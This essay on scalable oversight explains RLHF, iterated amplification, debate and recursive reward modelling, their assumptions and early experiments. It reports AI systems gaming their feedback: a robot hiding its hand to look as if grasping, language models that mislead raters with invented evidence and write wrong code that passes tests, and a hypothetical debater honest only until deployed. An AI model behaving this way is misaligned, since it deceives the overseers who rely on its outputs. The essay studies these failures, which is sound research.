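# How Theoretical AI Alignment Proposals Changed When They Became Experiments

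## Training AI on work that people cannot check

AI alignment is the branch of AI research concerned with making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of this research concerns training, in which developers score a system's outputs and adjust the system to produce more of what scored well. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving correct training feedback on work that the person giving it cannot fully check, and the term also covers methods meant to solve that problem. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published three such methods, called iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. These were mainly arguments about future systems, accompanied at most by toy experiments. Researchers have since turned parts of them into larger experiments, and each time they have had to choose a stand-in for a system too capable for its judge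 to check fully.

### Learning from human judgments

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) distinguishes tasks by where the training feedback can come from. A program can score some tasks, such as playing a board game or sorting a list of numbers. When no program can score a task, a person can often demonstrate it for the system to copy, or judge the system's attempt. A person can do neither for some tasks, such as planning a whole city's public transport or guarding a large computer network against every possible attack.

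A standard method trains AI on tasks that people can judge but not easily demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to video games and simulated robots. The program controlling the robot starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which clip a person would prefer, and it gives every clip a score. Reinforcement learning trains the first program, by trial and error, to get higher scores. These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour as the robot improves.

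The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two clips, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to win the comparison. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so the scores only rank outputs against each other and don't measure quality on an absolute scale. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one human answer in ten is random, since raters make mistakes even on easy pairs.

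The method requires little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's account of the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took one person less than an hour, while the program practised for about 70 simulated hours. The rater only had to recognise a backflip, not perform or define one. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

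Developers later applied the method to language models, the programs behind chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The language model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to increase the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, and a language model trained hard enough to raise the score will exploit the reward model's errors.

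Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer against a known solution or run tests on the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable by program wherever possible, partly because training can exploit flaws in a learned reward model. For open-ended work, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer option in which developers write explicit criteria and another language model scores each answer against them. This saves human labour but does not solve the oversight problem, because the training is only as good as the model that does the scoring.

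### When the rater cannot see the flaw

The 2017 experiments had already produced a simple case of this failure. A robot being trained to grasp an object, with a person judging it on video, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the rater approved. Each step of the procedure had worked as designed. The rater judged honestly, the reward model learned those judgments, and reinforcement learning raised the score, but the score measured only how a grasp looked from one angle. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth. They could do that only because they knew the hand was empty. When the work is a transit plan or a long technical argument, there may be nobody who knows that it is flawed.

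*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) originally used "scalable oversight" to mean training AI when good feedback takes too long to give often. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. A user could judge the result well after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example, so developers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on visible dirt may sweep the mess under the rug, though a user who inspected the office could still find it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the term as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. With such systems, more hours of inspection may not help. The 2018 proposals attempt to solve this harder problem, though several would also save time on the easier one.

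Language models show the same failure as the grasping robot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, using rewards built to resemble ordinary human approval. They hired people to judge the outputs, giving them three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before one version of the training and 65.1% after it. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence. On the programming task, it wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

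Nobody had instructed these models to mislead anyone, which makes the result more worrying than earlier demonstrations in which researchers planted the deception. It is still evidence about the milder problem, because the raters lacked time more than ability. People without a time limit had settled the correct answers to the reading questions and written the tests that decided whether a program was correct.

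User approval can also diverge from accuracy for social reasons. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same language model several sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a different answer, the model answered 81.9% of questions correctly if told to put accuracy first, compared with 59.6% with no special instructions. People who talked with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from separate tasks, so the study does not show anyone choosing a particular false answer over a true one. But it suggests that training on user approval alone would favor a less accurate assistant.

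### Self-play and the game of Go

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how much help a person needs to supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others once they see the result. With a third kind, people cannot tell whether an answer is right even when they see it, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to understand. The paper's main reason for thinking that supervision might still be possible for these tasks is the board game Go.

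In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays it far better than any person. If AlphaZero proposes a move, a novice cannot tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the strongest reply it can find, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game is over and the novice can count the score. The result is evidence about the original move, even if the novice understood nothing in between. It is not proof, because it comes from only one of an enormous number of possible games, and that game is informative only if both sides played well.

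AlphaZero became strong through self-play, or training against copies of itself. The winner of each game gets the reward, and because the opponent improves at the same rate, the program always has a well-matched opponent and needs no human examples of better play. The rules of the game determine who won, so the feedback stays correct however strong the players become. Irving and colleagues hoped to keep self-play but have a person, rather than the rules of a game, decide which AI system won a debate.

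I would expect most of the trouble to come from replacing the rules of Go with a human judge, if only because a person can be flattered or confused. Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to establish whether people could judge debates well. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied their paper, acknowledges that human judges may be too biased or not smart enough, even when the dispute has narrowed to its simplest point, and that self-play, though successful in games, has no theoretical guarantee of reaching the best play.

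### Capability gaps and information gaps

The proposals concern systems more capable than their judges, and no general-purpose system in 2018 met that description. AlphaZero was superhuman at a few board games and could do nothing else. Language models could not sustain an argument, and OpenAI called them "insufficient for this task". When its researchers introduced iterated amplification, they described work beyond human scale as "too hard for a prototype project".

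Better models remove only part of the difficulty of running experiments on work that people cannot check. An experimenter needs to know the right answer to tell whether a judge reached it, which usually means choosing a task that somebody can check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that AI systems had begun to produce work that hurried people, non-experts and sometimes experts struggle to follow, but it still treats imitating the future gap between AI systems and their human judges as the core difficulty in designing these studies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, likewise concluded that all current experiments, including their own, rely on imperfect substitutes and that none fully reproduces the situation the proposals describe.

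Most substitutes create one of two kinds of gap. In a capability gap, the system reasons better than its judge. In an information gap, the system has seen something, such as a text or an image, that the judge has not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tests the two separately. In one condition, a stronger language model argues before a weaker one. In the other, the same model fills every role, but the judge has no access to the text under discussion.

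Information gaps are much easier to build than capability gaps, since the experimenter only has to hide something from the judge. OpenAI did this in its first debate experiment and said it had replaced capabilities the judge lacks with "knowledge the judge lacks".

Supplying missing information can close an information gap but not a capability gap. Suppose two advisers disagree about what happens in a story the judge has not read. If one of them produces a genuine quotation, that may settle the dispute, because the judge is able to reason about it. A judge who cannot follow a piece of reasoning is worse off, because every line of it was already in view. An honest adviser then has to find an explanation the judge can follow, and there may not be a short one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reports an experiment with a text hidden from the judge, cautions that its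 result may not carry over to differences in skill at reasoning or persuasion.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with letting the judge answer alone, using language models as judges on nine tasks. Debate made the judge more accurate when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed, and judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing.

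Using a weak language model as the judge creates a capability gap, but that gap may not resemble the one between a person and a much more capable system. The weak model may also follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. So I would not treat this setup as more realistic than hiding information from the judge. Either kind of experiment can succeed when the original proposal would fail, or fail when the proposal would succeed.

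### Four fates of an assumption

An experiment can rarely test a whole proposal, so it helps to ask what happened to each of the proposal's assumptions. Suppose some doctors claim that a daily pill, taken at home alongside a low-salt diet, lengthens life.

A study tests an assumption if the results could have refuted it. For example, a trial tests whether a pill lengthens life if it gives half the patients the pill and half a dummy, and then counts deaths. A study supplies an assumption if its design guarantees it, as when nurses make sure patients take the pill by watching them swallow it. A study drops an assumption if the assumption plays no part in it. For example, a trial drops an assumption about diet if it lets patients eat whatever they like. A study redefines an assumption if researchers keep its name but measure something else, as when they report a "survival benefit" based on a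 blood marker instead of how long patients live.

A study can reasonably test only some of a proposal's assumptions. Researchers who tested them all at once would not know what had gone wrong if the result was disappointing. For example, a drug trial can have staff watch patients take their pills to learn whether the drug works, but the result isn't evidence that people will remember to take the pills at home. An experiment can also test one assumption while guaranteeing another. Self-play in Go tests whether training a system against a copy of itself produces strong play, while the rules of the game determine the winner without error.

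## What amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling assumed

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, all proposed in 2018, each give a person AI help with judging AI work. They differ in where the help comes from and why the person could trust it.

### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a training procedure involving an AI system X and a human expert H, who can ask several copies of X for help with hard questions. Amplify^H(X) denotes H and these copies working together.

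To answer a question Q, H asks a copy of X a smaller question that bears on it. H does this a fixed number of times, reads the replies and then writes an answer to Q. Suppose Q asks which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. H might ask one copy of X which design is more useful to passengers, another which costs less, and a third what could go wrong with each. To combine the replies, H has to make value judgements, such as how much money a more reliable service is worth. No formula defines a good answer here, so X has to learn what counts as one from how H chooses the subquestions and weighs the replies.

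The next step is distillation, in which developers train X to predict the team's final answers from the questions alone. The improved X then joins H in a new team, which can answer harder questions than the old one, and X trains on the new team's answers.

H could not take part in every session, so a second model, H′, learns from recorded sessions to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. X trains on answers that H′ and X produce together, with no person involved. H keeps recording new sessions because X's replies change as it improves, and H′ has to learn how H would respond to them.

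X begins by answering at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer somewhat harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X to answer, and X learns to copy those answers too. If H always asks three subquestions, ten rounds correspond to a tree with about 59,000 questions at the bottom, although each round involves only one level of splitting.

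After training, developers discard the tree of subquestions. X has learned only from the team's answers, so it may reach them by a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues wanted X to have this freedom because splitting an interesting problem into parts and solving them separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But a person who has read every subquestion and trusts the team's method cannot assume that X's method is also trustworthy.

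The key assumption, in their view, is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy. They believed this for several reasons. The gain can be small, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, so it does not matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. Nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics. Human organisations have all these difficulties and still often outperform individuals. The comparison is imperfect, though, because colleagues share years of background that H would have to include in each subquestion.

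Better answers are not necessarily safe ones. Christiano set out three safety conditions in the online discussion of *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a post announcing the paper on recursive reward modelling. They form a chain. If X does what people intend, then so should a team made of H and X. If the team does, and is smart enough to supervise the next X, then so should the next X. Christiano expected that either amplification or distillation would turn out to contain almost all of the difficulty. The amplification paper adds a requirement about the choice of training questions, which brings the total to five assumptions:

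1. A person who coordinates several copies of the current system answers better than one copy does.
2. Amplification preserves alignment: if the copies do what people intend, so does the team.
3. Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the overseer is smart enough relative to the system in training.
4. Amplification produces an overseer that is smart enough.
5. The training questions cover the questions people care about and also the subquestions that come up along the way.

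Assumption 4 is stronger than assumption 1, because a team slightly better than X can teach X something and still fail to notice that the next X has learned something harmful. Assumption 2 can fail even if every copy is honest. Three copies might each correctly answer a narrow question about the transit plan while H forgets to ask about the one problem that would make the plan fail.

The paper's experiments, on algorithmic puzzles, replaced H with a program that already contained the right way to split each problem.

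### Debate

Irving and colleagues defined debate as a game with five steps. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question. Each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Finally, training pushes each system to win as often as possible, and a win for one is a loss for the other. After training, users need only the opening answer, without the argument.

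Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, temperatures, prices and every other destination, but the debate follows a single line of argument. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and a player who changes the argument loses. If both players are strong, this one line can be evidence about all the others, as in a single game of Go.

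Debate works only if attacking a false answer is easier than defending one. Irving and colleagues made that their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. If it holds, they hoped that in every Nash equilibrium (where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone), both players would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hoped that training could find play close to an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

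The rules of debate don't require either player to lie. Unlike a barrister, who has to argue for the client, Bob can agree with Alice if her answer is right, and then try to win by giving a better argument for it. Irving and colleagues nevertheless suggested assigning one player to lie in early experiments. They reasoned that if an honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well would choose it. Such an experiment tests whether honesty wins, but not which answer the players would choose to defend.

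"AI safety via debate" admits that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous. A program can't simply reward both players whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty that it could apply. If it tried, the players could agree on the same lie and both be rewarded. Debate instead depends on each player having a reason to expose the other's lies.

### DEBATE = PSPACE

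The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require. A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a list much faster than by trying every group. PSPACE is a larger class, made up of problems a program can solve with unlimited time but with memory limited to a fixed power of the problem's size.

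Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning within the limit that defines P, and they let the debaters have unlimited computing power. With no debaters, H can answer only questions in P. If Alice can hand H one piece of evidence, H can settle questions in NP. If Bob can reply to Alice's evidence x with a statement y, the question becomes whether Alice has some x that holds up against every possible y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

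q is true if and only if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and the output 1 means that Alice wins. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, the game covers all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues took the last step from a textbook theorem, but a short argument shows why it is true.

A program with s bits of memory, counting its current position in its own code, has at most 2^s possible states. If it returns to an earlier state it will loop forever, so a run that finishes takes at most 2^s steps. Alice claims that the run ends with the answer "yes". She states what the memory contains halfway through and at the end, and Bob names the half in which he thinks she is wrong. Alice then states the contents at the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on. After about s exchanges a single step remains, and H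 checks whether it follows the program's rules.

If Alice's claim is true, she can describe the run correctly every time, and Bob never finds a false step. If it is false, at least one half contains an error whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob can always choose a half that does. With best play on both sides, Alice wins exactly when the program's answer is "yes". A program with 100 bits of memory could run for about 10^30 steps, but the debate about it takes around 100 exchanges. Debate with such a judge cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a single program could check every possible debate in turn, reusing the same memory, and work out who wins.

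Irving and colleagues gave counting prime numbers as an example. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but the best method they cited for counting the primes among the 2^n numbers with up to n binary digits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. In a small debate, Alice might claim that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her figures must add up to seven, so she says four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits the three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She then says that one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the latter, and Alice has to pick a number, so she picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

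The judge has done three additions and tested one number. If there were 2^100 numbers instead of 16, the debate would need 100 halvings, but the judge would still test only one number. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

However, the judge has not checked the count. If Bob had mistakenly disputed the range from 0 to 7, Alice could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total. The verdict is reliable only if Bob disputed the right range, and to be sure of that, he needs to know the correct counts himself. In this model, debate removes the limit that a weak judge places on training, but training is still limited by what the debaters can compute.

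Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same dependence explicit in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). By his definition, a method reaches a class of problems if a person who knows that the trained model is optimal would be right to trust its answers, even if the person couldn't verify them. One commenter objected that if problems this hard really are outside P, no physical machine can play optimally on them, so an argument about optimal players establishes nothing about the systems people will actually train. Another replied that results about ideal training are still worth having, and that a training algorithm deserves more trust if somebody has proved that it would find the best strategy given unlimited resources. Both points seem right. The theorem shows that a judge's weakness need not restrict what training can reward, which rules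 out one way debate could have failed, but it doesn't estimate how far a good but imperfect debater will depart from honesty.

The replacement of a person by a polynomial-time program matters too. The same discussion includes the remark that a person can solve a small enough puzzle of a theoretically hard kind but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Irving and colleagues described the whole comparison as an analogy, and they discussed several ways in which real arguments differ from counting primes:

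- Much evidence is a matter of weighing many weak considerations. Alice can summarise them and let Bob challenge any part, but this works perfectly only if a simple operation such as addition combines the parts.
- Some processes involve chance. Alice could choose the outcome of each random event so that every single step looks plausible while the final result is wildly unlikely, and Bob would have no false step to point to.
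- People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If the judge starts out convinced of something false, Bob's best argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

They were more hopeful about mathematical proofs. Suppose Alice says that the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages is in a particular lemma. Bob defends the lemma, and the two narrow the dispute to one logical step. A judge who doesn't know what the words mean may still see that the conclusion follows from the premises, and Alice cannot switch to another step, because she has already said where the first mistake is. They expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

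Training could fail as well. Both systems might become honest, lose the skill of spotting lies because they no longer meet any, and then be beaten by a version that goes back to lying. The players also have to be about equally strong, since Alice could otherwise tell lies that Bob is unable to refute. Self-play takes care of this by using one model for both sides. Debate therefore has six assumptions of its own:

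6. Before the judge in question, lying is harder than refuting a lie.
7. When neither player can do better by changing strategy, both are honest.
8. Training finds play close enough to this point for honesty to survive, and stays there.
9. People can judge correctly where a debate ends up, after a reasonable number of statements.
10. The two debaters are about equally strong.
11. Systems trained by debate are about as capable as systems trained without it.

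Assumption 8 is about machine learning and assumption 9 is about people, so experiments can test them separately. Researchers can test assumption 9 by having people play both debaters and measuring how well the judges do. They can test assumption 8 by having programs debate before a judge program whose way of judging is fixed in advance. Irving and colleagues published one small experiment of this second kind, in which programs argued about handwritten digits.

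### Recursive reward modelling

Reward modelling had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from a person's comparisons. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted to extend the method to work that a person cannot evaluate unaided, such as code written directly in machine instructions, the design of a company's computer network or a change to an ecosystem whose effects appear years later.

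Their procedure builds a series of AI agents. The user trains the first agent, A(1), by ordinary reward modelling on a task simple enough to judge. A(1) then helps the user evaluate the work of A(2), and in general A(k−1) helps the user evaluate A(k). The helper might summarise a large amount of data, look up relevant facts, or solve a part of the problem that the user has separated out. The user then trains A(k) by reward modelling, using these evaluations. Leike and colleagues thought it might make more sense in practice to train all the agents together, and that the agents might even be copies of a single model.

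The main example given for recursive reward modelling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A user would have to read each whole novel before giving feedback, which makes training slow and expensive. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less writing than a novel. Most educated people could do these jobs, so a user can train the helpers by ordinary reward modelling.

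Leike and colleagues state the procedure's two assumptions at the outset. The first is that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. They reason that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning had already done well with concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog. The second is that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Otherwise, training a helper to evaluate A(k) would be as hard as training A(k) itself, and the series could not start.

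Leike and colleagues noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They argued that checking becomes easier than answering again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But a user can accept a persuasive explanation that is wrong, so how much an explanation helps depends on how well the user can find its errors.

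They also cited complexity theory. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Nobody has proved this, and Computational Complexity still described it as an open problem in December 2026. A week and a half earlier, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) had reported Anthropic's computer-checked proof of the algebraic counterpart, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. That result leaves P versus NP open, and nobody yet knows whether there is a fast way to count the solutions of an NP problem. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle the matter for recursive reward modelling. It would establish that checking is easier for some precisely defined problems as they grow larger, but not that a reader with a plot summary can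 tell a good novel from a bad one.

The helpers' tasks must also cover the whole evaluation between them. If no helper checks whether the novel copies somebody else's book, A(k) gains nothing by being original, and training may push it towards copying if that improves the plot and the prose. This danger is greater than in an ordinary review, where a forgotten question usually concerns a feature nobody was trying to exploit. Leike and colleagues suggested training one agent to propose how to divide up an evaluation and another to point out what the proposal leaves out. That should help if the second agent can recognise omissions that the user and the first agent both missed.

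The second requirement is that errors do not build up, which they called an important open question. A helper's small mistake could lead the user to reward the wrong behaviour in the next agent, which then helps evaluate the one after that. They argued that if training can keep the errors bounded, one can reason as in a proof by induction, where each agent's good behaviour follows from that of the agent before it. This reasoning requires every stage to succeed. If each stage had a 95% chance of preserving good behaviour, independently of the others, ten stages in a row would have only about a 60% chance. They hoped to make the process correct itself, for instance by using several helpers at once or by training agents to look for earlier mistakes.

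The assumptions of recursive reward modelling are then:

12. A reward model can learn what users intend with sufficient accuracy.
13. For many important tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.
14. The division of the evaluation leaves out nothing that matters.
15. Errors stay bounded as each agent helps to train the next.

Leike and colleagues reported no experiment with the recursive procedure. They presented it as a research direction whose success nobody could guarantee.

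### How the three proposals compare

The most practical difference between the proposals is who decides what to look at next.

| | Amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subquestions | The human expert, and then a model that imitates the expert | The debaters, when they decide which point to contest | The user, who divides up the evaluation |
| What the AI system learns to do | Give the team's answers without the team | Give answers and arguments that win | Do work that a reward model scores highly, or help to evaluate such work |
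| What the system trains on | Answers to copy | One verdict on each debate | Scores learned from the user's assisted evaluations |

Amplification and recursive reward modelling are easy to confuse because both divide up work. In amplification the expert splits the question, whereas in recursive reward modelling the agent does the whole task by any method and the user splits only the evaluation of the result. In the discussion of Vika's post, Leike gave the example of one agent that proposes a plan and another that names the plan's largest weakness. The user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. The first agent therefore needs a plan that holds up against any weakness the second one finds, just as the first player in a two-turn debate needs a move that holds up against every reply. Leike and colleagues regarded their proposal as a form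 of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling for the distillation step, though people disagreed at the time about how much of it was new.

Irving and colleagues argued that debate and amplification are approximately equivalent, though they look different. Their argument starts from two standard descriptions of the complexity class PSPACE. It is the class of problems that correspond to games of polynomial length between two opponents, which is how debate reaches it. It is also the class of problems that a program can solve by calling itself repeatedly to polynomial depth. Amplification is similarly recursive, since H puts a question to X and X's answer stands in for a further round of subquestions.

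The parts of amplification can be matched to the parts of debate. Amplification needs something to answer questions, something to choose subquestions and something to combine the replies into a final answer. The answerer corresponds to one of the debaters, and whoever combines the replies corresponds to the judge. The questioner, which chooses the subquestions, corresponds to the other debater, except that it learns by imitating a person rather than by trying to expose the answerer's mistakes. Developers could remove this difference by training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers, or by training debaters partly on statements written by people.

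Without such changes, debate has an advantage when there are very many possible subquestions. In the holiday example with 1,000 destinations and a judge who can compare two at a time, debate needs two statements, because Bob only has to name one place better than Alice's. Amplification would need something like a knockout tournament with ten levels of comparisons. Debate can also work when no person could choose a good subquestion, because the debaters choose it.

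Christiano and colleagues pointed out that in amplification an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, whereas a debater answers while defending a position on the main question. This makes amplification attractive because a copy that doesn't know about the larger dispute has less reason to slant its answer.

Christiano said in the 2018 discussion that debate and amplification were nearly equivalent "in the sense that probably either they will both work or neither will." From this forecast, Christiano concluded only that the questions raised by both methods were probably good ones to work on. Hubinger's later results qualify the theoretical argument for the equivalence. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) proves that forms of amplification and recursive reward modelling can reach EXP, while listing the original form of debate at PSPACE. (HCH is an idealised version of amplification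 in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.) EXP is the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time, and it contains all of PSPACE. The proof allows chains of model calls that can be exponentially long, whereas Irving and colleagues had compared debate with recursion of polynomial depth. So the match between the two methods depends partly on how one idealises them.

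It also holds only for ideal participants. Real people might be good at judging arguments but poor at thinking of subquestions, or the other way round. An experiment in which a skilled debater easily misleads judges is evidence against assumptions 6 and 9, but it doesn't refute assumption 1, which requires people to be able to split up a question.

All three proposals share one more assumption. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, observed that earlier writing had mostly examined one proposal at a time or had concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. Outer alignment means that training rewards the right thing. Inner alignment means that the trained system actually pursues what training rewarded, and not some other aim that happened to earn the same rewards. A debater could win honestly throughout training because it wants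 to be deployed, and stop being honest afterwards, even if every verdict had been correct. The 2018 papers did not overlook the general problem. Christiano's condition on distillation covers it, Irving and colleagues expected developers to need other methods alongside debate for unfamiliar situations, and Leike and colleagues discussed agents whose behaviour fails to match a correct reward. But better feedback is what the three procedures were designed to supply, and for the rest they depend on a further assumption:

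16. A system that receives correct feedback throughout training learns to do what the feedback rewarded, and continues to do so in situations that training did not cover.

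## The first experiments: algorithmic puzzles and handwritten digits

The papers that proposed amplification and debate each included a small experiment. Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle, and Irving and colleagues had programs argue over pictures of handwritten digits. Both experiments used a program in place of the person. The researchers knew every correct answer, so they could measure how often each method gave a wrong one.

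### Amplification on five puzzles

The simplest puzzle uses permutations. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 sends each number to one of the 64 and never sends two to the same number. Applying σ k times, starting from x, gives σ^k(x). The model in training, X, is given all of σ and has to find σ^k(x) for values of k from 2 to 63.

H, the human expert in the proposal, was here a program that the researchers had written. It never sees the whole permutation. It can look up a single step, and it always gets the right result. For anything longer it uses two rules:

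σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

To go an even number of steps, H asks X where half that many steps leads, then asks X where the same number of steps leads from there. If the number is odd, H looks up one more step at the end. For example, let σ send 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5 and 5 back to 1. To find σ^13(1), H asks one copy of X for σ^6(1) and gets 4, then asks another copy for σ^6(4) and gets 2. Finally, it looks up σ(2), which is 7. Counting out all thirteen steps also ends at 7.

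At the start of training, X answers at random, but H can answer questions that take two or three steps using lookups alone. X learns to reproduce those answers. H and X together can then handle four to seven steps, and once X has learned those, eight to fifteen. Two more rounds of doubling bring this to 63 steps, without anyone giving X the correct answer to a long question.

Mistakes can compound because the team needs two correct replies from X to produce one correct answer. If X were right 95% of the time on independent questions, the team would be right only about 90% of the time at the next level. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next.

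The other puzzles work similarly. The last column shows how many times the researchers called on H in all of training.

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | Go half the distance twice, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Find the two earlier values, then look up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
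| Wildcard search | What is the total of a function over all binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

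In the shortest-path puzzle, H cannot work out which point comes first on the path, even by asking smaller questions. So it asks X the same question, and gets a second candidate either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It checks that each candidate is next to x. If both are, it asks X for their distances and keeps the closer one. The team's answer is then slightly better than X's own guess, which is all that amplification needs. This is probably closer to how a person would have to work on a real problem than halving a number of steps is.

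### What the comparison measured

The researchers compared amplification with training the model directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower than direct training. The researchers had not expected it to match direct training, since it is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers.

Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. These figures count different things, because a call to H yields an example of how to split a question and combine the replies. H′, the model that imitates H, learns from those examples and then works with X to produce training answers in bulk. Amplification reduced the expert's labour because H′ only has to learn a simple rule, such as halving the number of steps. X still learned from at least as many answers as in direct training,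 and it needed somewhat more training steps.

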